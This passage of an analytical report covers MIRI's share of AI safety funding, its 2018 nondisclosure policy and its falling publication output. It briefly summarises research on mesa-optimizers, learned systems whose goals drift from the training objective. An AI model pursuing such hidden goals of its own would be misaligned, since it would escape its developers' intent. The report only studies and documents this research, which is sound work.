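Neither number comes from company records. The lowest plausible headcount is seven, the number implied by Farquhar's forecast that industry would spend $2.1 million in 2017. For the highest, one observer counted 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety in September 2018, and another 38 who worked on it part-time. The 37 presumably include people at universities and nonprofits, so they are a generous upper limit for the companies in 2018, though the teams may have grown by the end of 2019.

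Later counts make 20 look reasonable. A few years afterwards, one estimate was 10 technical safety researchers at DeepMind and 10 at OpenAI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. These counts depend on who is considered to work on safety, and would be higher if they included everyone who improved the reliability of a company's models.

The figure of $300,000 per year of research work is probably too low for 2019. MIRI, a nonprofit, spent about $320,000 for each of the roughly 19 research staff it had late in the year. Many of them had joined during the year, so the cost per year of work was higher still. Pay varied widely. MIRI's best-paid employee received $428,513 in 2019, while nobody else listed on its tax return had a salary as high as $150,000. For companies, McAleese assumed that a researcher costs about twice their salary once benefits,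 offices and computing are included. He estimated roughly $400,000 at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI, but for a later period, when salaries had probably risen.

These headcounts and prices give the following shares for MIRI, with CHAI and Ought included in every total:

| Industry researchers | 2018, at $300,000 | 2018, at $600,000 | 2019, at $300,000 | 2019, at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47% | 37% | 54% | 46% |
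| 20 | 32% | 21% | 40% | 29% |
| 37 | 22% | 13% | 30% | 19% |

The extremes are unlikely. Seven researchers in 2019 would mean that the companies had not grown since Farquhar's forecast, while 37 at $600,000 each would mean applying OpenAI's cost per researcher to people who worked at universities. Without these cases, MIRI's share of technical spending in 2019 was probably between 30% and 45%.

The September 2018 headcount allows a separate check that does not require knowing who employed whom. MIRI had about 13 research staff that autumn, judging from its later totals. Together with the other 37, that makes 50 full-time researchers, of whom MIRI employed 26%. At $300,000 each, the other 37 would have cost $11.1 million, making MIRI's $3.66 million 25% of the combined spending. This is somewhat below the 32% estimate, which assumes 20 people in industry. Including part-time researchers would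 lower MIRI's share of spending further, to 21% if each spent a quarter of their time on safety.

### Adding the strategy groups

Farquhar's totals included strategy research, so later totals must include it too to be comparable. FHI is the largest addition and the hardest to measure, because no spending figure for 2018 or 2019 is available. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, mainly for AI safety work. Spent evenly, the grant would come to about $4.5 million a year.

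Three smaller groups reported their spending. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge spent £801,000 (about $1.0 million) in the year to 2019. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent $250,000 in 2019. The Effective Altruism Foundation, whose main project by then was a research institute concerned with AI and future suffering, spent $1.1 million.

Together with FHI, these groups add about $6.9 million to the 2019 total. If industry is still counted as 20 researchers at $300,000 each, MIRI's share drops from 40% to 28%. For 2018, the same method adds $6.5 million and lowers the share from 32% to 20%. Both results slightly understate MIRI's share, since the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also studied pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and FHI may not have spent its grant evenly or entirely on AI.

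Including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology would change MIRI's share more than including the three smaller groups combined. Counting a full year of the center's grant, $11 million, for 2019 would reduce MIRI's share to 18%. There are good reasons to leave the center out. It opened only in 2019, so it cannot have spent at that rate all year, and it worked mainly on near-term national security questions, which Farquhar's definition excludes.

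### The six years together

The table below lists Farquhar's totals for 2014 to 2017 and the constructed totals for 2018 and 2019, which assume 20 industry researchers at $300,000 each. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | MIRI's expenses | Technical total | MIRI's share | Whole-field total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 1.75 | 54% |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 2.35 | 70% | 3.28 | 50% |
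| 2016 | 1.76 | 4.66 | 38% | 6.56 | 27% |
| 2017 (forecast totals) | 2.12 | 5.66 | 38% | 10.5 | 20% |
| 2018 (constructed) | 3.66 | 11.6 | 32% | 18.1 | 20% |
| 2019 (constructed) | 6.05 | 15.1 | 40% | 21.9 | 28% |
| All six years | 16.2 | 40.3 | 40% | 62.1 | 26% |

Over the six years, MIRI accounted for about 26% of the field's spending and 40% of its spending on technical research. These shares depend on the assumed number and cost of industry researchers in 2018 and 2019. Assuming 37 researchers at $600,000 each in both years lowers the whole-field share to 17%, while assuming seven at $300,000 each raises the technical share to 50%.

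The last two years affect these figures most, because both MIRI and the field spent most of their money then. The totals for those years are also the least reliable. A simple average of the yearly shares, which gives the tiny field of 2014 as much weight as the larger one of 2019, would be 33% for the whole field and 53% for technical research. The simple average might be better for judging who shaped the field's early ideas, but the pooled figure is the right one for showing where the money went.

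MIRI certainly grew rapidly between 2018 and 2019, but the rise in its share also depends on the assumption that industry did not grow at all. If companies had 10 safety researchers in 2018 and 20 in 2019, MIRI's share of technical spending would have fallen from 43% to 40%. On either assumption, MIRI was spending a large part of the technical field's money when it stopped publishing most of its results.

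The field is now much larger. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports about 620 full-time technical staff in 2025. Worldwide spending on existential risk from AI had reached a little over $100 million a year by the mid-2020s, according to McAleese's estimate, reported by DT Next.

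## The 2018 nondisclosure policy and MIRI's reasons for it

On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made "an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI expected that the usual reason for releasing a result would be a specific safety benefit it foresaw.

Soares did not list exempt subjects or say who would decide. He described the aims of MIRI's 2017 research programme at length but said that MIRI would not share its technical details any time soon. Most of the work in MIRI's many other lines of research was also nondisclosed by default, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). MIRI added that the part it wrote up publicly was unrepresentative of the whole. The agent foundations work that kept appearing after 2018 is therefore an incomplete record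 even of MIRI's theoretical research.

Soares wanted the option of releasing a finding only to selected groups, such as other closed safety teams or organisations with a strong commitment to security and the common good.

Computer scientists normally post their papers online for anyone to read. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the move seemed useful, if only because it would give others data about the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future.

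### Secrecy at MIRI before 2018

In 2010, when it was still the Singularity Institute, MIRI had already withheld at least one piece of work from publication for similar reasons. A reviewer of AI safety charities who knew of the case thought the institute had never released the work and had perhaps forgotten it.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's early theory of how to choose in situations such as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Neither involved any practical engineering, so MIRI's threshold for concern was evidently low.

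In 2017 MIRI made secrecy a planned part of its research. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) says that staff would explore some very preliminary ideas in private at least through late 2017, and would reconsider in the autumn whether to make any of these projects public. MIRI wanted to lower the risk of hastening general AI and to spare its researchers from having to weigh the dangers of each new result.

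MIRI continued its public work alongside the private projects. Soares had scored its 2016 progress on logical uncertainty and related problems at 5 out of 5, but he predicted a 2 for 2017, partly because MIRI was putting fewer hours into some areas and partly because he expected progress to be harder. A drop in MIRI's public results after 2016 is therefore not necessarily an effect of the 2018 rule.

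That December, MIRI described the kind of project it would trust to build general AI. Its requirements included "research closure," strong operational security, and trustworthy leadership. MIRI still aimed to share its own insights with leading AI developers.

The 2018 rule turned a trial with a review date into an open-ended default for most of MIRI's research. Even people who followed MIRI closely had not expected this. A year earlier, the charity reviewer had understood that the secret research would largely add to the existing programmes.

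### Could alignment research speed up AI?

MIRI feared that a better understanding of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might also help others build more powerful systems. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why some insights would be safe to publish and others might not be.

One example was interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores the square root of 2 as a single rounded number, and rounding errors can build up unnoticed over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, it stores a lower and an upper bound instead. If a number is known only to lie between 2 and 2.1, its square root must lie between 1.41 and 1.45. The bounds limit how large the error can be, but they don't make the calculation faster. Publishing such a method would not accelerate AI, and MIRI would want to spread alignment insights of this kind as widely as possible.

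Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, even though probability theory alone can't sort pictures of cats and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. A similar alignment insight might lead to more capable AI years later, by a route nobody could have predicted. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying disclosure, possibly for a very long time.

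This argument is weaker if general AI arrives soon. If existing deep learning methods were already close to it, new theory would have little time to influence how companies build AI. In 2017 MIRI's research staff had become more inclined to expect general AI before 2035, which weakens this case for secrecy. Soares replied that people at MIRI disagreed about the timing and he did not want a policy that was safe only if general AI came soon.

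MIRI also said that its early results were of little practical use to machine learning researchers. This is compatible with its concern about speeding up AI, because the danger lay in what might later follow from the results. But safety researchers outside MIRI could have built on the same results over the same years. To justify secrecy, MIRI needed a reason to think the harm from faster AI would outweigh what those researchers would gain, and the comparison with probability theory shows only that the harm is possible.

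The fear did not apply equally to all safety research. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter called rk asked whether one could believe both that research into the foundations of intelligence might need caution and that research that could only help align systems built with existing methods might not. MIRI later exempted a researcher whose work was close to the second kind.

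Thomas Kwa, who worked on a MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023, came to think that the fear of harm from sharing research had too little evidence behind it. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes the worry that if Kwa's team talked about its work, Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking, which was useful for both alignment and capabilities (what AI systems can do), might spread among alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI. Kwa thought the team should have shared more. Soares replied that he thought some of his ideas might speed up AI, which was very different from being confident that any of them worked.

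A modest chance of serious harm can be a good reason for caution, though a weaker one if caution also slows safety research. MIRI expected caution to speed that research up.

### Self-censorship

MIRI believed that its researchers would think better if they did not expect to publish. Figuring out where an idea might lead takes a lot of work, and researchers who had not yet done that work tended to avoid the idea. Soares had noticed this in himself, and he suspected that the ideas they were avoiding included most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

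MIRI had tried closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. MIRI meant the 2018 rule to extend this freedom to everyday work. Researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues without worrying about its dangers until they considered publishing it.

Davidmanheim, a commenter on Bensinger's post, compared the problem to one in biosecurity, where researchers avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks because doing so might give bad actors ideas. He wrote that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses is a real burden. A researcher whose work MIRI funded described a habit much like the one that worried Soares, publishing most of their work but not pursuing lines of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk.

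However, the evidence for an improvement is weak, because it consists of researchers' impressions of their own thinking, and they knew what the closed rooms were for. The retreats may also have worked well for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Two years later, MIRI observed that small research retreats in general seem to lead to unusually productive conversations, and thought that much of the retreats' energy came from their novelty and fixed length.

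### Writing and focus

MIRI also wanted to spend its time on research instead of explaining it. Soares wrote that, while working mainly on the new programme, he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually, because he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a result is unpublished because MIRI considers it too risky to release or because nobody has found time to write it up.

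MIRI's own statements cast doubt on this reason. In 2017 MIRI had said that the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers often outweighed the effort of writing up results. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. A year later, MIRI reported that work on "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper about systems that develop goals of their own during training, had "significantly clarified our own thinking". If writing is part of the research, skipping it saves less time than the writing would have taken. The time-saving argument is stronger for rough ideas that a researcher may soon discard.

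Soares also made a related point, which he did not consider major, that researchers spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others. He noted that people who did early-stage scientific work were often solitary or isolated, and that many startup founders found it useful to work in secret.

Ben Pace, another commenter on Bensinger's post, found this persuasive. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said he had learned to trust his own abilities while working alone for three years in the 1940s. But examples like this are a biased sample, since people who spent years alone on a bad idea rarely became famous for it.

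Pace also thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. MIRI had largely accepted that loss. Soares believed outreach and field-building already made up most of the work motivated by concerns about general AI, and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the central research problems.

### Who would have used the early work?

Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's ideas at that stage to those of Michael Faraday, a nineteenth-century physicist who discovered many electromagnetic effects but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most researchers could likewise wait for a clearer version of MIRI's ideas. People who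 had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood the reasons for the research anyway.

At least one reader had found the earlier papers as unhelpful as Soares feared. This person wrote a year later that they had wasted most of the time they spent trying to understand MIRI's work, until Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI produced an explanation that made some sense to them.

The Faraday comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In Soares's account, Maxwell arrived at his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had followed MIRI's rule, Maxwell might have had to join his laboratory to see that work. It hardly mattered that most scientists had no use for the notes, because Maxwell did, and MIRI could not know in advance which reader might build on its research in the same way.

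Donald Hobson replied to Bensinger that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers, and that someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading what it had published. He suggested posting rough notes online once MIRI was confident that they were safe, since dedicated readers did not need formal papers. This would have saved writing time, but MIRI would still have risked publishing something dangerous, because it thought that it could take years to see where an idea led.

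The commenter TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's impact on the world, and thought it would be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew. TurnTrout still thought the policy might be beneficial. Duplicated work also has some value, and another commenter cited NASA's practice of having three teams build the same software separately because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. NASA can compare the three versions, but people outside MIRI could not compare their work with its undisclosed research.

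Soares conceded part of this objection. He acknowledged that the policy hurt collaboration with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and he invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. With fewer outside collaborations, it would have fewer chances to find and assess new researchers. Visitors and remote colleagues could give less feedback. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that might have sped up their own work. Keeping secrets would also create social and practical burdens.

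Soares promised to work hard on the recruiting problem, and he was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full.

Without these drawbacks, MIRI would have adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018 it no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, and funding was less of a constraint. The large gifts of 2017 therefore helped make secrecy practical, because with less money MIRI would have had more need to show donors its results.

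Kwa's project is an example of lost feedback. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI. He pointed out enough problems with the team's research and its plan for having an impact that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect many easy discoveries. This is only one project, and the team's inexperience contributed to its difficulties, but Soares had predicted this kind of loss.

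### Could anyone check the speed-up?

Soares expected the policy to produce "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. Counting papers cannot test this, because the policy would reduce the number of papers whether the research went faster or slower.

MIRI's reports on its own progress do not show how secrecy affected its research either. In December 2019 Soares said that the new research was going more slowly than he had expected, and a year later he judged that it had largely failed. But it might have gone even more slowly in the open. Soares could not say whether it failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. An outsider is even less able to isolate the effect of secrecy, especially since MIRI was also hiring rapidly and moving into software at the time.

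Another approach would be to compare the researchers who published with those who did not, but the two groups worked on different problems, and people with less worrying topics presumably found it easier to publish. A fair test would need two similar teams, one open and one closed, and a trusted outsider to judge both. MIRI's closed retreats came closest to an experiment, but MIRI reported only what the participants felt. Clark had hoped for data about the consequences of secrecy, but the most useful data would also be internal.

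### How the rule worked in practice

Individual researchers could have more freedom than the announcement suggested. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote that his research would remain public by default and that MIRI had agreed to this as a reasonable exception. Hubinger, who had just finished an internship at OpenAI, worked on inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a system adopts the goal its developers train it to pursue. He thought this work required collaboration with both safety researchers and the wider machine learning community. He still intended to check his results for possible harm before publishing them.

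In a comment on Hubinger's post, Soares said that, as he understood the policy, a research programme should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. He wrote that the policy was there "to enable researchers, not to annoy them". He added that researchers who felt uneasy about publishing would benefit greatly from keeping their work private by default. He also warned that because machine learning rewards publication, many people would be too quick to decide that a result was obviously safe.

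The 2019 version sounds looser than the rules at the closed retreats Soares had described in 2018, where ideas could be shared outside only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. But it still required unanimity, so one doubtful colleague could keep a project private.

In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI referred to Soares's comment, described its management structure as flat, and said that its researchers formed their own views of what to work on. Several of them published regularly. In 2020 these included Hubinger, Garrabrant, and Demski on the staff, and two research associates, Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong, who was based at FHI. MIRI considered its most interesting public work that year to be Garrabrant's new model of agency and Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. Both are theoretical,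 so they reveal little about the software-based research that was MIRI's largest focus.

People who worked with confidential ideas had a harder time. Kwa's team of junior researchers, with Soares as a part-time mentor, formed a single "info bubble". Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that team members could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. The project was meant to help them absorb Soares's way of thinking, so they couldn't easily separate their ideas from his. Before sharing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which ideas had influenced which, and this discouraged its members from sharing at all.

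Secrecy also restricted discussion inside the project. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were too close to insights about capabilities. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed if the team had had full access to them. Kwa and one of his interviewers had also both heard that former MIRI employees had complained about having to build one piece of a project without knowing its purpose. If those accounts are right, the secrecy sometimes prevented the free internal discussion that the 2018 policy was supposed to encourage.

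Participants disagreed about how strict the arrangement was. Jeremy Gillen, who joined Kwa's team in May 2023, found the security requirements basically reasonable. Soares said that he had made his agreement with one member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others were bound by Hebbar's judgment about what to keep private, not by any obligation to Soares. He acknowledged that some of the team may not have known this. Such confusion could lead people to say less than the rules allowed.

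Another commenter on Hubinger's post had warned of this problem in 2019, writing that someone who accepts the wrong secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, for fear of letting something slip. The commenter thought this made confidential work a bad trade-off for almost everyone, and was glad that Hubinger would keep writing publicly.

### What became of the rule

MIRI does not appear to have formally repealed the policy. It was in force in December 2019 and in December 2020, when MIRI gave up the 2017 programme as its main effort. The restrictions on Kwa's team in 2022 and 2023 came from a separate agreement, so they do not show whether the policy still applied.

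MIRI became more open about its views in 2021 and 2022, when its staff debated with other people working on AI risk and wrote up many of their background beliefs. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It planned to expand its research team, partly to communicate results better, but did not say whether the 2018 nondisclosure policy still applied.

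By December 2024, MIRI was doing "much less" alignment research than before, according to a member of its communications team. It has published some of its newer work, and in *Import AI 421* (2025), Clark described one such paper, on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. Publishing that paper carries little of the risk that worried Soares in 2018, because it is about restraining AI development. The nondisclosure policy probably matters much less now because MIRI does so little of the research it covered. These changes did not make public the results MIRI had already withheld.

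## What MIRI published before and after the policy

MIRI's published output fell steeply while its spending rose, and most of the fall came before it announced the nondisclosure policy. The *All MIRI Publications* page lists 56 articles for 2014 to 2020, 50 of them from the first four years.

### Articles by year

Some of the 56 papers are very slight. Sixteen appeared only as MIRI's own technical reports, working papers or brief notes, while the other 40 also appeared on a preprint server or in a conference, journal or book. The table gives both counts. The last column shows how many papers the charity reviewer discussed as MIRI's own in the annual reviews, which began with 2016.

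| Year | Articles on MIRI's list | Also released outside MIRI | Papers the charity reviewer credited to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 10 | – |
| 2015 | 14 | 7 | – |
| 2016 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 2017 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Excluding its own technical reports, MIRI released an average of 8.5 articles a year from 2014 to 2017, with no clear trend, and then output dropped suddenly to an average of two a year from 2018 to 2020. The full list suggests a steady decline from 2014 on, but the early decline happened mainly because MIRI issued fewer technical reports.

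Blog and forum posts took over some of that role. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* lists ten examples of recent work, such as "Smoking Lesion Steelman" and "The Happy Dance Problem". Only one of the ten is on the publications page. A short result that would have become a technical report in 2014 could easily have been a forum post by 2018, and only the report would count as an article.

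The same document also gives MIRI's yearly ratings of its progress in each research area, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Between 2016 and 2017 the number of listed articles fell from 12 to 7, but the ratings fell in only two of five areas. The rating for logical uncertainty and related problems fell from 5 to 2, as Soares had predicted, the year after logical induction came out, and the rating for specifying the right values for a system fell from 2 to 1. MIRI gave more weight to one large result than to many small ones, and it counted work it had not yet written up. These rules are sensible, but MIRI was grading itself, and it left out research it did not expect to make public soon.

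### Blog posts, co-authors and affiliates

The count for a single year can vary widely depending on what is included. MIRI's publications page has one article for 2020. In its year-end update, MIRI named 17 new public works by its staff and research associates, counting each long series of posts once. Eight were by Evan Hubinger, four by Abram Demski and three by Stuart Armstrong. The other two were Scott Garrabrant's series on agency and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on reasoning when the true hypothesis isn't among those considered. By that count, MIRI produced as many public items in 2020 as in 2014.

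The charity reviewer focused on papers. When asked for its top achievements of 2017, MIRI named posts on its research forum, especially three that posed and solved a problem about how agents playing a game can form stable models of one another. The reviewer found the posts interesting but unfinished, and would not give MIRI credit for them until it turned them into papers. The reviewer acknowledged that this made 2017 look like a poor year, and that counting the posts would have made MIRI look much more productive.

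Credit for joint work is a separate problem, because MIRI's page lists co-authored papers the same way as papers written entirely by staff. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), for example, is by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, one of MIRI's research associates. The page also includes a large survey of when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The charity reviewer generally assigned a joint paper to its first author's organisation, so neither of these counted as MIRI's.

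The most systematic count of the whole field is the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020) compiled to help donors compare organisations. They looked for papers motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI) that had real content on safety and were meant for other researchers. They set a low bar for quality and did not require peer review. They tried to find every such paper from 17 organisations, including MIRI, for 2016 to 2020, and found about 360.

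Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their analysis because their coverage of posts was too haphazard. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author gave it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding, and they split the credit equally among the linked organisations. A paper with one MIRI author and four from another group therefore counts as half a paper for each. They knew that the real contributions were seldom equal, but had no practical way to measure them.

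The database has no yearly series for MIRI. Riedel and Deibel found that technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They could not explain the drop and decided not to analyse how each organisation's output changed over time. The drop also affected CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, so a low count for MIRI in 2020 isn't necessarily due to secrecy. With blog posts and other web pages included, the number of technical items rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020, so MIRI may not have been the only group relying more on posts.

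Using the database, the charity reviewer reported that MIRI had the third most citations for technical safety research over the five years. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Most of MIRI's citations probably went to work from before the policy, since 19 of its 25 listed articles for those years date from 2016 and 2017, and older papers have had longer to be cited.

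The database and MIRI's page list different papers for 2020. MIRI usually files a paper under the year it first appeared, while Riedel and Deibel changed the date once a journal published it. They therefore placed "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein, in 2020, although it had been available since at least 2017. Apart from blog posts, every MIRI item they had for 2020 was an old preprint redated in this way. Their 2020 items do not include the one article on MIRI's own list for that year.

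### Did MIRI publish "essentially nothing" in 2018?

The charity reviewer wrote in December 2018 that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions, and called this a consequence of the new policy.

This is nearly right for papers by MIRI's staff. The publications page lists two articles for 2018, neither with a staff member as first author. One was by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. The other, by David Manheim and Garrabrant, developed an idea from one of Garrabrant's blog posts.

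The statement is wrong about research in general. Garrabrant and Demski's "Embedded Agency", MIRI's fullest explanation of its theoretical programme, came out that autumn as a series of posts. An archive of LessWrong posts on GreaterWrong (2018) dates the full text to 15 November, a week before the policy announcement, and estimates its reading time at 54 minutes. MIRI's page lists it under 2019, when it became a preprint. Counting it under 2018 instead would give that year three items and 2019 two. The reviewer discussed it among the exceptions, along with a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano of OpenAI, a dialogue defending MIRI's indirect approach, and an illustrated explanation of some results about logical induction.

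MIRI, too, made only modest claims for its public work that year. In its fundraiser, it called its examples of recent agent foundations results "relatively small" compared with a result on tiling agents that Soares had not yet written up. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the year's public results as interesting but not groundbreaking. Garrabrant had predicted a rating of 3 for progress in decision theory and gave it a 2.

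The reviewer's explanation is harder to accept as it stands. MIRI announced the policy on 22 November, so the announcement cannot have prevented papers from appearing in the preceding ten months. Secrecy could still have kept some papers from appearing, because MIRI had been doing some research privately since 2017. According to MIRI, more of its 2018 research turned out to be non-public than Garrabrant had expected when he made his predictions early that year, which suggests that private research spread before the policy existed. But MIRI was also putting less effort into writing papers, and its public counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

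MIRI warned that its ratings for 2018 were not a good guide to its overall progress, and it made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

### The main publications from 2018 to 2020

"Embedded Agency" builds on the 2014 agenda's point that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and divides the resulting problems into four groups. Two of them, decision theory and world-models, were already in that agenda. The other two are "robust delegation", the problem of building a highly capable agent that one can trust with a task, and "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping the parts of a system from working towards goals of their own. The charity reviewer found the series very intuitive, but thought that little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

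"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, is about subsystem alignment in machine learning. Training searches for a system that scores well on some objective. That system may itself be an optimizer, meaning it searches for ways to achieve a goal, and its goal may differ from the training objective. The standard comparison is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who often want other things. Hubinger and his co-authors called such a system a "mesa-optimizer" and described conditions that make one more likely, such as training in more varied environments. They gave definitions and arguments but no experiment in which a mesa-optimizer appeared.

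In "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" (2019), Kosoy studied how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid mistakes it cannot undo. The usual guarantees for such systems assume that every mistake is recoverable, because a learner that must try everything will eventually try something fatal. Kosoy's algorithm can hand a decision to a human adviser. The adviser never makes a fatal choice and has some chance of making the best one, so the learner can learn good actions by watching. Kosoy proved a limit on how much worse this learner does than one that acts optimally from the start.

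Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper, "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents", is about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Any behaviour fits any set of preferences if the person's biases can be chosen to match, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. Researchers at CHAI later tried to learn preferences and biases together in small simulated worlds and did reasonably well by assuming that people act close to optimally.

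Manheim and Garrabrant's "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018) is about measures that stop working once people or machines optimize them, as when a school raises test scores without teaching pupils more. Garrabrant had proposed that this happens in at least four ways, which may need different remedies.

The one listed article for 2020 is Hubinger's "An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI". It evaluates each proposal on whether the training objective is good, whether the system would adopt that objective, whether the training is affordable, and whether the finished system could compete with less safe ones. Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames" also appeared in 2020 as posts, but MIRI listed only the 2021 paper. The usual model of an agent assumes set inputs and outputs and a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Garrabrant treats the boundary as a choice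 about how to divide up a situation, so different divisions of the same situation can produce different agents.

Only three of the listed articles were first released between the announcement and the end of 2020. Hubinger led two and Kosoy led the third. None was led by a staff researcher working under the default rule. Kosoy was a research associate. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out before Hubinger joined the staff, and MIRI exempted his later research, including the overview, from the rule. Demski and Garrabrant continued to release posts but led none of the three articles.

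MIRI had published so few new papers by January 2021 that its home page still listed "Logical Induction", from 2016, as one of three "recent papers".

### Theoretical or empirical?

Of the 56 articles, 48 are theoretical and eight are about strategy or ethics. None has an experiment on a machine learning system as its main result.

| Years | Theoretical | Strategy or ethics | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
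| 2014–2015 | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| 2016–2017 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018–2020 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Three items were hard to classify. "Botworld" (2014) is a program that simulates a toy world for studying agents that are part of their environment. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015) involved writing software for a program that checks mathematical proofs. Both required coding, but neither tested a system that learns. Grace's 2017 survey collected data from hundreds of AI researchers, so it is empirical in the ordinary sense, but it belongs with strategy because the data are about people's forecasts. Counting all three as empirical would still leave 95% of the list in the other two categories.

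Classifying the papers by subject would give a different result. "Risks from Learned Optimization", "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" and Hubinger's overview are all about learning systems, so every paper first released after the announcement was about machine learning, though all used theoretical methods. Someone who sorted papers by title could easily conclude that MIRI had become an empirical group. Riedel and Deibel's categories do not distinguish theoretical from empirical work, because they put proofs and experiments together under "technical" research, which they separate from "meta" research such as forecasting and governance.

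Adding the blog posts does not appear to change the result. All 17 pieces MIRI named for 2020 are definitions, proofs, proposals or conceptual arguments. Demski's four include a new argument against causal decision theory and an explanation of how logical induction changes the usual view of probability.

The absence of experiments is striking because MIRI was doing much more programming in these years. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes a significant shift towards research that lends itself to "code experiments", alongside an expanded agent foundations programme. In another notice, MIRI refers to the new projects' "much greater reliance on hands-on programming work". Little or none of that programming appears in the articles. The public record therefore supports a firm conclusion about MIRI up to 2016, before the private programme began, when almost everything it published was theoretical.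 From 2017 on, the tally covers only the work MIRI chose to release, which it called "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole.

### Cost per article

Dividing MIRI's expenses by the number of listed articles gives dramatic figures:

| Year | Expenses | Articles | Expenses per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | 17 | $56,000 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 14 | $118,000 |
| 2016 | $1.76 million | 12 | $147,000 |
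| 2017 | $2.12 million | 7 | $303,000 |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | 2 | $1.8 million |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | 3 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 1 | $7.7 million |

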